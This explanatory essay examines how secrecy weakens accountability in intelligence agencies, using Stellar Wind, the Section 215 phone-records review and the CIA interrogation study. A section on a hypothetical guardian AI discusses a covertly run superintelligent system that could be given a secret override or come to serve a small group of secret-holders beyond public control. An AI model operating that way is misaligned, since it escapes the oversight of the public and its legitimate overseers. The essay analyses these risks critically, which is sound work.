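# Secrecy and the Long-Run Accountability of Covert Security Institutions

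## Secret agencies, guardian AI and the meaning of accountability

Covert security institutions are government bodies that do much of their work in secret. Almost every state has some. Their staff spy on foreign governments, look for terrorists and enemy agents, and sometimes interfere in another country's politics while hiding who is behind it. Secrecy is useful because a target who learns that his phone is tapped will stop talking on it. But voters and legislators have trouble correcting conduct they cannot see. Scholars disagree about how serious this problem is, whether it grows as an agency ages, and how much of it outside oversight can remove. Besides historical cases, the debate now includes a hypothetical one, a very capable AI that a government might build to protect humanity from catastrophe and might run in secret.

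Much of the evidence is American, because inquiries such as the Senate's Church Committee of 1975 made an unusual amount of information public. Three agencies come up repeatedly. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and carries out covert action. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and pursues foreign spies and terrorists inside the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

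### How a government keeps a secret

Classification is the legal marking of information so that only cleared people may see it. The American rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The order was still in force in 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the system (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026). An official with classifying authority may mark a document only if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security and can identify or describe that damage. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The marking normally expires within 25 years, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources.

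The order also forbids officials to classify anything to hide a violation of law, an inefficiency or an embarrassment. But the people who could tell that a document hides a crime are mostly those already cleared to read it. The order encourages them to challenge a wrong marking, and they can appeal to a panel of senior officials. That panel is part of the executive branch, however, and an agency head who loses there can take the matter to the President. Members of the public can also ask for a review of a document, but only if they have some idea that it exists.

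To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need for the information in his or her work. Some information is also restricted to a compartment, which limits it to a named list of cleared people. Joining the list requires a formal briefing, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2008), the body that coordinates American intelligence, calls "indoctrination" and insiders call being "read in". Each compartment requires its own briefing, according to the Department of Defense's staff training page *Sensitive Compartmented Information*, so even a long-serving officer with a Top Secret clearance may know nothing about a given compartment.

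The same order provides for special access programmes, which add controls beyond the normal ones for information at the same classification level. Only a few top officials, such as the Secretary of Defense, can ordinarily create one, and they are supposed to keep the number of programmes to an absolute minimum and the number of people inside each reasonably small. For an extraordinarily sensitive programme, an agency head may limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director, who must then do the office's checking alone.

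Secret agencies both collect intelligence and carry out covert action. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), written for the US Congress, distinguishes the two by what stays hidden. Secret collection, which officials call clandestine, hides the operation itself. An agency that taps a cable, for example, wants nobody to notice the tap. Covert action hides the sponsor. American law defines it as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role becoming apparent. When the CIA organised the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, the government's fall was public but the CIA's role was hidden. Covert action can therefore mislead the public in a way that secret collection usually does not, since people see the result and may blame or credit the wrong party.

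### Accountability as a chain of three links

"Accountability" can mean little more than good conduct, but the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens argued in 2007 for a stricter sense. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum entitled to an explanation, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

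Applied to a secret agency, Bovens's definition of accountability requires an overseer who learns what the agency did, judges it, and can impose a consequence. Bovens points out that openness alone is not enough, because a published document obliges nobody to examine it. A conversation with an overseer who has no power to act is not enough either. A sanction must be possible, but it need not follow in every case or come from the body that found the fault. An ombudsman can expose waste and leave a parliament to put pressure on the minister. This works in open government because the ombudsman can publish. Secrecy makes it much harder, since an inspector who learns something may have no right to tell the people who could act on it.

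Secrecy can block accountability by preventing overseers from learning what an agency did, judging it, or imposing a sanction. Suppose that a legislature sets up a bureau to tap the telephones of foreign diplomats, and a team in the bureau starts tapping a newspaper reporter as well. If the team tells nobody, the oversight committee does not know to ask about the tap. If a clerk tells the committee, but the bureau's director replies that the reporter was meeting a foreign spy and that the proof is too sensitive to show, the members cannot tell whether the tap was justified. If they see the proof and find it worthless, their secrecy oaths stop them from explaining to the full legislature why it should cut the bureau's budget. The vote fails, the director keeps his job, and the tap continues, as it does in the other two cases.

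Economists and political scientists describe the same difficulty as a problem between a principal, such as voters or a legislature, and an agent that works on the principal's behalf. An information asymmetry exists when the agent knows things about its own conduct and results that the principal cannot learn. Every large organisation has some information asymmetry, but in a secret agency the law protects it and punishes employees who reduce it without permission.

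### Shallow and deep secrets

Overseers can only ask about things they have some inkling of. In 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones in dealings between private parties. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, but not what was said, faces a shallow secret and can press for an answer. The secret is deep if she has no idea the meeting took place, and then she cannot ask about it, however vigilant she is.

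The legal scholar David Pozen (2010) applied the idea to government in *Deep Secrecy*, treating depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. His example is an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The secret is deepest when only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know. Telling more CIA officers raises the chance of a leak, but they share similar training and outlooks. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers may change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law, the plot is illegal, and they can take their objection to other officials. If the President announces that he will remove the prime minister "by any means necessary", the secret becomes shallower although the plan is still hidden, because thousands of people can now guess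 at it. If the public learns everything the day after the killing, Pozen would still count the plot as deep, since nobody outside had a chance to influence it.

He admits that the measure has a weakness, because a secret's depth depends on how one describes it. During the Second World War every American could assume that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed at an atomic bomb, so the project was shallow under the first description and deep under the second. His partial answer is to ask whether what people knew gave them meaningful notice of what officials were doing. By that test, a published classification order makes government secrets in general a little shallower, because everyone can read how the system works, but it can still protect a programme that no citizen would have imagined.

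A secret's depth also doesn't settle whether it is justified. Pozen accepts that governments need to hide plans from enemies and deliberate in private, and that some deep secrets may be benign. But he finds deep secrecy much harder to defend as a practice, because no one outside the circle can check the people inside it. Shallow secrets can also be worse than they seem. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. An agency can acknowledge a programme while hiding that it breaks the law. An overseer doesn't know to ask about a deep secret but can at least ask about an acknowledged programme. Accountability then depends on whether the answer is good enough to judge by.

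### The idea of a guardian AI

A guardian AI is a hypothetical system, far more capable than people, with standing authority to protect humanity from catastrophe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something close to this, an "AI Nanny", in a magazine essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), and then in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the point at which machines improve too fast for people to predict or steer the result. In the essay, Goertzel argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that governments react too slowly, and that nobody yet knows how to build a much more powerful AI that is reliably friendly. So he suggested a limited one to gain time. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, draw on worldwide surveillance, control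 a large force of robots, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work. After at most 200 years it would hand over to a more intelligent successor. Goertzel called the idea odious and compared it with government, which he also thought odious and necessary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since argued that some future technologies could make very large-scale preventive surveillance necessary for survival.

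LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about AI risk, reports an early technical objection to the Nanny from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argued that making such a system safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence, so building the Nanny first would save little work. If they are right, a guardian AI may never be a sensible project. But solving the technical problem would still leave open who gives the system its orders. Goertzel worried that the builders might secretly add an override so that the machine obeyed them alone. He replied that rivals who suspected an override would probably capture and torture the builders for the password, which gives the builders a reason not to add one. He also argued that an open, international, democratic development process would make a secret override less likely.

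Both replies depend on openness. The first deters rivals only if they suspect an override, and an override that nobody suspects is a deep secret in Pozen's sense. A classified government project cannot, by definition, use the second. Another of Goertzel's safeguards has a similar weakness. He wanted the Nanny to have a strong inhibition against actions that most people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. In a secret programme, people would not know in advance, and might never know, so the system's forecast of their opinion would replace their actual opinion. Goertzel also rejected the fear that the machine would become corrupt, because he considered "power corrupts" a fact about human psychology. Even if he is right, power could still corrupt the people with access to the machine.

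### The feared slide

Even a guardian AI that does not misbehave might, if run in secret, come to serve its secret-holders, the people who have access to the programme and can direct its use. They might be career officials, as Michael Glennon's thesis of double government would suggest, or a president and a few advisers. The system could serve them without a coup, by pursuing purposes that the public never approved and has no means of stopping, while everyone involved believes they are protecting the country.

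There is no guardian AI to observe, so the nearest evidence is the record of secret agencies run by people. The feared slide has four steps, and that record can support or contradict each one.

1. The mandate widens. Powers that a legislature or president granted for one purpose end up in use for others. The test is to compare what the founders authorised with what the agency was doing ten or twenty years later, and to find out who approved the difference. Open agencies expand as well, so growth alone does not convict secrecy.
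2. Fewer insiders can object. Compartments shrink the circle of people who know enough to protest. Here one can look at who was read in and from which offices, and at whether anyone who did protest changed the outcome.
3. Outsiders cannot judge the results. An agency claims that its methods work, and the evidence stays classified. This step is hard to test from outside, almost by construction, but now and then an investigator with full access has checked an agency's claims, and those comparisons are worth a great deal.
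4. Exposure fails or comes too late. What matters is how many years passed between the start of an abuse and its discovery, whether official overseers or a leak brought it out, and whether anybody then faced a consequence.

The steps plausibly reinforce one another. A wider mandate gives an agency more to hide, and hiding it requires tighter compartments, which leave fewer people able to correct a false claim of success. But one step can occur without the others. An agency might be very bad at proving its results yet keep strictly to its mandate for decades, which would be evidence against the slide as a whole.

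A slide is a tendency over time, so one bad episode does not show it. DeVine notes that no law required President Dwight Eisenhower to inform Congress when he authorised the CIA's operation in Iran. That is evidence of weak oversight in 1953, but not of a slide, since the order came from the elected president and concerns a single moment. Evidence of a slide would be a run of years in which the same institution did more than its founders had allowed and fewer people could stop it. A scandal that led to lasting, tighter limits would be evidence against one.

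The historical sample is also skewed in both directions. Agencies that stayed within their powers gave reporters little to write about, so the known cases overstate how common abuses are. But the most closely guarded abuses may never have come out, so the known cases may also understate how common they are. No one can say which distortion is larger, so counting scandals is a poor way to estimate the rate of abuse. Better evidence comes from investigators who could read an agency's own files, on routine work as well as abuses.

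## How compartments weaken checks among insiders

When outsiders do not know that a programme exists, only people inside the government can object to it. Agencies employ lawyers and inspectors partly to raise such objections. A compartment can disable these checks even if nobody overrules a lawyer or orders an inspector to stop.

Suppose an agency starts a programme of doubtful legality. Its managers, or the senior officials who sponsor it, decide who needs to know. They have to admit the engineers and analysts who will run it, but when they seek legal approval they can pick a lawyer whose views they already know. His opinion is kept in the compartment too, so lawyers outside it cannot check it for mistakes. The agency's inspector general, its internal auditor, has no reason to examine a programme he has never heard of. An engineer with doubts cannot take them to her usual supervisor unless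 he has also been admitted to the compartment. If she asks whether the work is legal, her managers can truthfully answer that a lawyer has approved it.

Managers who sincerely believe that a programme is lawful and urgent may see a sceptical lawyer as a delay and one more possible leak. Even when they act in good faith, they are choosing the people who will judge them.

### Who knew about Stellar Wind

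The best documented example is the NSA's warrantless surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, code-named Stellar Wind. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a special court before intercepting communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush signed a Top Secret authorisation that let the NSA intercept these communications without a court order. The agency collected the content of international calls and emails with a suspected link to terrorism, along with bulk metadata, the records of who contacted whom. Bush renewed the authorisation every month or two for more than five years.

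Most of what the public knows about the compartment comes from a joint report by the Inspectors General, or internal watchdogs, of the Justice Department, Defense Department, CIA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009). It includes the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which covers the legal dispute in detail. A lawsuit by *The New York Times* forced the government to release further declassified parts in January 2016 (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2016). Several central figures declined interviews or did not reply, so the motives behind some decisions remain uncertain.

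David Addington, the Vice President's lawyer, drafted the first authorisation. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told the inspectors general that nobody else at his agency, not even its general counsel, had helped to write it. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the programme's legality on the day he learned of it, about four weeks before the first legal opinion that dealt with it directly.

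John Yoo wrote that opinion as a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the president and the agencies on what the law allows. He argued that FISA could not constitutionally stop the president from conducting warrantless searches to protect national security. Two deputies normally review an opinion before it goes to the head of the office. Yoo told Ashcroft in writing that this one had skipped that review because the subject was so sensitive and time was short. His superior, Jay Bybee, later said he had not known that Yoo was working alone on a compartmented programme. A colleague believed that Addington and the White House Counsel, Alberto Gonzales, had picked Yoo for his expertise in presidential war powers.

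The two reports give dates for most of the people who might have checked the programme:

| Person | Position | When they gained access |
|---|---|---|
| John Ashcroft | Attorney General | 4 October 2001 |
| General counsel | NSA | 4 October 2001 |
| James Baker | Justice Department's lawyer before the surveillance court | Late 2001 or January 2002 |
| Royce Lamberth | Presiding judge, surveillance court | 31 January 2002 |
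| Colleen Kollar-Kotelly | Lamberth's successor | 17 May 2002 |
| Inspector general | NSA | August 2002 |
| Patrick Philbin | Yoo's replacement as adviser to Ashcroft | Late May 2003 |
| Jack Goldsmith | Head of the Office of Legal Counsel from October 2003 | 17 November 2003 |
| James Comey | Deputy Attorney General | Early 2004 |
| Other judges | Surveillance court | January 2006 |
| Jay Bybee | Head of the Office of Legal Counsel, 2001–2003 | Never |
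| Larry Thompson | Deputy Attorney General, 2001–2003 | Never |

Baker learned of the programme almost by accident, after he noticed strange, unattributed wording in an application to the court. The NSA's lawyers learned earlier, but one of them had to judge the programme from a partial description. The surveillance-law blog emptywheel (2015) quotes the NSA inspector general's account of how the general counsel telephoned the lawyer responsible for interception work and "talked around" the secret. That lawyer concluded on 9 October that the authorisation was lawful, two days before he was cleared for the programme.

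Admission rules differed for operators and overseers. Hayden could clear operational staff at the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, and he eventually passed that power to the programme's manager. He needed White House approval to clear members of Congress, judges of the surveillance court or his own inspector general. By the end of 2003, hundreds of operational staff had access, but only five Justice Department officials did. The White House turned down Ashcroft's request to admit his deputy and his chief of staff.

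Gonzales told the Justice Department's inspector general that national security required a short list of people with access to the programme. He also thought extra lawyers were worth less than extra operators because all lawyers would "have opinions". He was giving his personal view, since the White House would not let him describe its deliberations, and Philbin, Goldsmith and Comey agreed that he later supported their review of Yoo's work. Still, the lawyers' job was to form an opinion on whether the programme was legal, and the inspector general called Gonzales's reasoning shortsighted.

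Even people with access could not always check much. Ashcroft told Lamberth that he was not seeking the court's approval. When Kollar-Kotelly asked about the president's authority, the Justice Department prepared a letter that mostly repeated Yoo's opinion, and she could read it at the White House but not keep it. The White House also prevented the NSA's general counsel from reading the department's opinions, even as late as 2003, and Addington refused to show them to the NSA's inspector general. The inspector general's office later conducted ten reviews of the programme's controls and found no intentional misuse. But those reviews tested whether staff were following the president's authorisations, not whether the authorisations were legal, and the office could not see the legal reasoning behind them.

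The compartment also caused problems for lawyers outside it. Baker had to keep NSA material out of ordinary surveillance applications, or at least tell the presiding judge about it. He asked lawyers without access to change their applications but could not tell them why. He let them decline to sign, and some cases had to go to other lawyers.

### March 2004

Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Philbin to replace him in advising Ashcroft. Philbin, who had practised telecommunications law, visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the programme worked. He noticed that Yoo had never mentioned a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. The omission was serious because Yoo had assumed that the act did not expressly cover wartime. Philbin and Goldsmith also concluded that Yoo had misdescribed some of what the NSA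 was collecting. By then Ashcroft had relied on Yoo's advice to certify the programme about 20 times.

At first, in August 2003, Philbin told Ashcroft that the legal opinions' reasoning was faulty but their conclusions probably were not, and that Ashcroft could keep certifying the programme. Addington made Philbin justify giving Goldsmith access. Once admitted, Goldsmith shared Philbin's concerns, and in December the two men took them to Addington and Gonzales. Goldsmith then spent weeks asking the White House to admit Comey, who agreed with the criticisms once he could read the opinions.

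Ashcroft went into hospital on 4 March 2004, hours after telling Comey that he accepted the legal objections, and Comey took over his powers. On 9 March, according to Comey, Vice President Dick Cheney warned him that refusing to recertify the programme would put thousands of lives at risk. On 10 March the White House briefed congressional leaders on the dispute and did not invite the Justice Department. That evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. Ashcroft refused to sign and told them that Comey held the authority. Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway, with a certification from Gonzales.

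Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating. Goldsmith advised him that the president's judgement that the programme was lawful bound the whole executive branch, which left the lawyers with little leverage except a threat to resign. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, all considered resigning, and Mueller drafted a resignation letter. Bush then told Mueller to work with Comey to resolve the legal problems, and he signed changes to the programme on 19 March and 2 April. That July, the surveillance court began approving parts of the collection in secret rulings. The Justice Department's inspector general thought the threatened resignations were probably a significant factor in Bush's decision to change the programme but could not be certain.

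The episode supports the claim that compartments weaken internal checks. Yoo's opinions stood for about a year and a half without any other lawyer in his office reading them, and the second lawyer to study them found a basic flaw within months. The inspector general concluded that the restrictions had undermined the department's role in making sure the government acted legally.

But it also suggests that officials cannot fully control what their chosen reviewers will say. Philbin was the White House's own choice, and Goldsmith got his job on Yoo's recommendation. Luck also played a part, since Goldsmith said the White House had wanted Yoo to succeed Bybee as head of the office and that Ashcroft had blocked it. If Yoo had got the job, the re-examination might have come much later, or only after a leak.

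### The stalled ethics inquiry

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed part of the programme. Early the next year the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, opened an inquiry into the lawyers who had approved the programme. Its investigators needed access to the compartment, and Bush refused, although the investigators looking for the newspaper's source had received their clearances promptly. The office closed the inquiry that spring. Gonzales, by then Attorney General, told the Senate in July 2006 that the president himself had made the decision to refuse access.

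The ethics investigators got access in November 2007, after Michael Mukasey replaced Gonzales, and reopened their inquiry. According to the inspectors general, they still had not finished by July 2009, more than seven years after Yoo's first opinion on the programme. The department's inspector general had gained access for some of his staff in 2006, but an official whose lawyers were under investigation had been able to decide whether the ethics inquiry could start. The ethics investigators already knew from a newspaper that there was something to judge, but the clearance system had kept them from learning enough to judge it.

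### How many reviewers are enough

Cutting the number of reviewers makes a violation less likely to be caught, even if each remaining reviewer is as likely to notice it as before. Suppose that a programme breaks the law and that each of *n* reviewers independently has a probability *p* of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.3, that chance is about 97% for ten reviewers, 51% for two and 30% for one.

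The formula assumes that nobody chooses the reviewers for their views. If managers pick people who share their legal theory, *p* falls. Ten reviewers who each have a 5% chance of noticing the violation catch it only 40% of the time, which is worse than two ordinary reviewers. The formula also assumes independence. If all ten rely on the same briefing, and it leaves out the illegal part half the time, reviewers who would have caught the violation 97% of the time catch it about 49% of the time. Stellar Wind had a version of this problem, because Yoo had not described the collection accurately and other people relied on his opinion. Finally, an official who notices a problem may keep quiet after seeing a sceptic lose access to a programme.

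For these reasons a longer access list does not guarantee a better review. Yoo also worked on the legal opinions for the CIA's harsh interrogation of detainees, another compartmented programme. At least three lawyers from his office, including Bybee and Philbin, wrote or supervised those opinions, and Yoo regularly consulted lawyers elsewhere in the government. But Goldsmith withdrew the best-known opinion in 2004. More people had reviewed the interrogation opinions, but they were working under the same pressure after the September 11 attacks.

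Daniel Levin, who later ran the Office of Legal Counsel for a time, told the Justice Department's inspector general that a lawyer whose opinion will stay secret, with no court to reject it, finds it easier to cut corners and very hard to refuse the White House during a crisis. He thought the opinions of Goldsmith's team were better than Yoo's because more people had argued over them, not because the team was cleverer.

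### Why officials classify too much

Compartments add restrictions to an ordinary classification system that already hides more than it needs to. The main reason is that an official who releases a real secret may lose their clearance and career, and may go to prison, while one who marks a harmless document Secret risks very little. The executive order allows sanctions for improper classification and tells officials not to classify when they have significant doubt about the need, but punishment for overclassifying is rare. Overclassification mostly harms other people, such as a colleague who can't read the document or an inspector who doesn't know it exists.

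Most classification is derivative, meaning that somebody repeats classified information in a new document and carries over the old marking, so one original decision can produce many classified documents. For fiscal year 2017, the Information Security Oversight Office counted fewer than 60,000 original decisions to classify something and roughly 49 million derivative ones. It put the cost of the whole system that year at about $18.4 billion. These numbers are rough, since agencies estimated their counts from samples, and the office later stopped producing annual totals of this kind. The cost figure includes guards, background checks and secure computers, much of which the government would need even if it classified perfectly, so it doesn't measure waste.

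Over-classification probably makes compartments more attractive too. If a clearance gives access to a huge amount of trivial material, the government has to clear many people, and a manager with a real secret will want to share it with fewer. Compartments can also protect officials from embarrassment. Levin said he could see that Stellar Wind was politically sensitive but never understood why it was so sensitive operationally. Decades earlier, the Church Committee had found agencies using security rules to shield illegal activities.

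### The case for compartments

The strongest argument for compartments is the harm a disloyal insider can do with access. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and identified many of the agency's Soviet sources. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten people. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, on and off, for more than two decades before his arrest in 2001. Each additional person with access is someone a foreign service might recruit, and the sources whose lives are at risk have no say in who gets it.

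Restricting information too tightly can also get people killed. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to share information about some of the hijackers, and it urged them to replace the culture of "need to know" with a duty to share. The government then put much more material on shared networks, which made large leaks easier. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from military networks, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, most of which she had no need to read for her job. The State Department responded by cutting off the military's Secret-level network from its cable database. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, made mass disclosures in 2013, and in 2023 investigators traced secret documents on a gaming chat site to Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Air National Guard.

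The Manning and Teixeira cases support the argument for compartments. Both could reach far more than their work required, and shorter access lists would have limited what they could take. The Ames case supports it less strongly, because his job gave him a legitimate reason to see many of the files he sold. Compartments reduce how many people can betray a secret and how much each one can betray, but they can't protect against someone who legitimately needs access.

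Compartments also hamper operations. FBI agents complained that Stellar Wind tips came with too little detail to act on, and many CIA officials told the inspectors general that too few of their working-level staff had access for the agency to make full use of the programme.

The security argument is weakest when managers of a large programme use it to keep out a handful of reviewers. Suppose that everyone with access has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year. A programme with 500 people then has a 39.4% chance of at least one leak, and adding ten lawyers and inspectors raises it to 40.0%. If those ten are as good as the reviewers in the earlier calculation, they also give the programme a 97% chance that somebody notices a violation. Stellar Wind was probably in roughly this position, with hundreds of operators and a few excluded lawyers. The security argument is stronger in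 a very small operation. If there were only ten participants, the same ten reviewers would double the risk of a leak, from about 1% to 2%, and if a leak would get an agent killed, an honest manager could reasonably want fewer reviewers.

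## Why outsiders cannot easily judge a secret agency's results

People cleared for a compartment can at least read its files, but voters and most legislators have to judge a secret agency largely by its own account of itself.

In other fields, people have ways to find out how well someone did a job for them. A patient who cannot tell whether a surgeon operated well can ask a second surgeon, compare hospitals' death rates or sue. Classification removes most of these remedies for a secret agency. Independent researchers cannot collect their own data, and a foreign government that catches a spy has its own reasons to keep quiet or lie.

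The public hears about a secret agency's disasters and the successes it chooses to describe, but rarely about its wasted effort. Intelligence officers often say that secrecy hurts their reputation more than it helps. President John F. Kennedy told CIA staff in November 1961, seven months after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, that the public hears about their failures and not their successes. He was right about spectacular failures, since everyone learns of a bomb that goes off, while officers who find one in time may say nothing to protect an informant. But an agency can easily hide a programme that produces nothing, because nobody outside notices when it fails.

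### What a claim of success is worth

Suppose that outsiders think a secret programme is as likely to be useful as useless, and that the agency always claims success when the programme is useful. The value of that claim depends on the probability, *f*, that the agency would also claim success for a useless programme. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the programme is useful, given a claim of success, is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*f*).

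An agency that truthfully reports every useful programme may also claim that useless ones were useful. If it does this for 10% of useless programmes, its claim raises outsiders' belief that a programme was useful from 0.5 to 0.91. If it does this for 90% of them, their belief rises only to 0.53, and they learn almost nothing from the claim.

*f* can be high even if nobody lies. A programme that sends the FBI thousands of telephone numbers will occasionally send one that belongs to a terrorist, and its managers may sincerely count that as a success even if the FBI already had the number. Outsiders cannot measure *f* because that requires knowing which programmes are useless. They can only estimate it from the few cases that somebody with access has checked.

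### What a quiet period is worth

An agency that exists to prevent disasters can point to their absence as evidence that it works. How much this proves depends on how often disasters would happen without the agency.

Suppose a catastrophe strikes at random, on average once in 100 years. The chance of 20 quiet years is e^(−20/100), or about 82%, with no agency at work, and 100% with an agency that stops every catastrophe. Twenty quiet years therefore multiply the odds that such an agency is at work by 1/0.82, or 1.22. An outsider who started at 50% should move to 55%. It would take about 230 quiet years to multiply the odds by ten. An agency that stops only half of all catastrophes is even harder to detect, because 20 quiet years multiply the odds that it is at work by just 1.11.

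A long period without attacks is much better evidence of protection against frequent dangers than against rare ones. If a certain kind of attack would otherwise happen every year, 20 years without one would be almost impossible by luck, so something must be preventing it. The public can therefore judge protection against common harms fairly well, but it can hardly judge protection against rare ones at all.

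The calculation also assumes that the rate of danger is known. If the true rate is once in 1,000 years, there is a 98% chance of 20 quiet years even with no guardian, so a quiet period is almost as good evidence of a safe world as of a good guardian. An agency has an incentive to give the higher estimate of the danger, and much of the evidence for that estimate may also be secret. To learn more, someone has to examine individual cases in which the agency says it stopped something.

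### The 54 successes

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The agency kept the records for five years. If analysts had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, they could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further.

The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which this programme, or a second one that collected the content of foreigners' communications, had "contributed to a success story". Politicians who defended the programmes often described these cases as 54 disrupted plots. The phone records had played a part in only 12 of them.

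The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) checked those 12 cases. The board, a bipartisan agency within the executive branch, had access to classified material, agency briefings and answers to its follow-up questions. It sorted the cases by how the records had helped, and some fit more than one category.

| How the phone records could help | Cases among the 12 |
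|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Ranking leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown terrorism suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The best-known case was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. He gave up the plan when he learned that he was being watched. The intercepted emails, which were unrelated to the phone records, had exposed the plot. The records' only concrete contribution was a previously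 unknown telephone number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

The strongest evidence for the value of the phone records was the case of Basaaly Moalin in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his number and a Somali number it was tracking for its connection to the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation of him, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending the group money. But his number was already linked to other FBI investigations, so agents might well have found him anyway. The board also doubted that the NSA had needed everyone's records to trace the contacts of one known foreign number. Looking at seven years of cases, it found none involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

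Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, rejected this assessment of the programme's value, though their separate statements did not challenge the account of the individual cases. Brand argued that a preventive programme might show its value only in the next large plot, when analysts would need to search years of records within minutes. Cook thought that ranking leads and ruling out false ones was valuable, but agreed that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

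Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The comparison is fair, but the owner of an alarm still needs some reason to think that it works. The board's majority pointed out that the phone records had given no advance warning of any of the attempted attacks on the subway, on an airliner on Christmas Day or in Times Square.

Brand also cited evidence that the records could have helped prevent the September 11 attacks. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The majority answered that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA had also known that Mihdhar held an American visa but had not told the FBI.

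The 54 cases do not show that the agencies' claims are always unfounded. The other 42 relied on the second programme, which the same board judged valuable against terrorism in July 2014. The list was misleading because it combined cases from both programmes, which made the first seem more useful.

### The interrogation cases

After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding and long periods without sleep. For years the agency told the White House, the Justice Department, Congress and its own inspector general that these methods had produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence that saved lives.

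The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) used more than six million pages of the agency's own records to test the CIA's claim that its interrogation techniques worked. Committee staff examined 20 of the success stories that the CIA had cited most often and most prominently, and found all of them "wrong in fundamental respects". In some, nothing the detainees said during or after the techniques was connected to the success. In the others, the government already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the CIA used the techniques on him. The staff also found that intelligence and law enforcement officials had considered some of the "disrupted" plots infeasible.

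The CIA's claims about its interrogation techniques had consequences even though the public couldn't check them. In March 2005 the agency sent the Justice Department a set of success stories, and legal opinions of 2005 and 2007 relied on such claims, which the lawyers had not verified, when they found the techniques lawful. The inspector general's 2004 review also repeated inaccurate information from CIA staff. Meanwhile, the agency's press office and senior officials gave journalists selected classified information. One officer explained in 2005 that "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered". An agency that controls the files can release the favourable parts and keep the rest secret, and readers have no way to correct for the selection.

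In a reply dated June 2013, which the CIA (2014) released on the same day as the study, the agency accepted some of the criticism. It agreed that it had never carried out a comprehensive, independent analysis of the techniques' effectiveness, that it should not have let contractors who helped to design the techniques assess whether they worked, and that some of its statements about the detention and interrogation programme had been inaccurate. But it maintained that the programme as a whole had produced unique intelligence that helped to disrupt plots and capture terrorists. It took no position on whether interrogators could have got the same information without the techniques, and called the answer "unknowable".

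The CIA was right that nobody can repeat an interrogation without the coercion and compare the results. But if nobody can know whether coercion was necessary, the agency had no basis for telling the Justice Department that the intelligence was otherwise unavailable. Many of the committee's findings did not depend on that comparison, because dated records can show that a detainee gave a name before the coercion began, or that another agency already had it.

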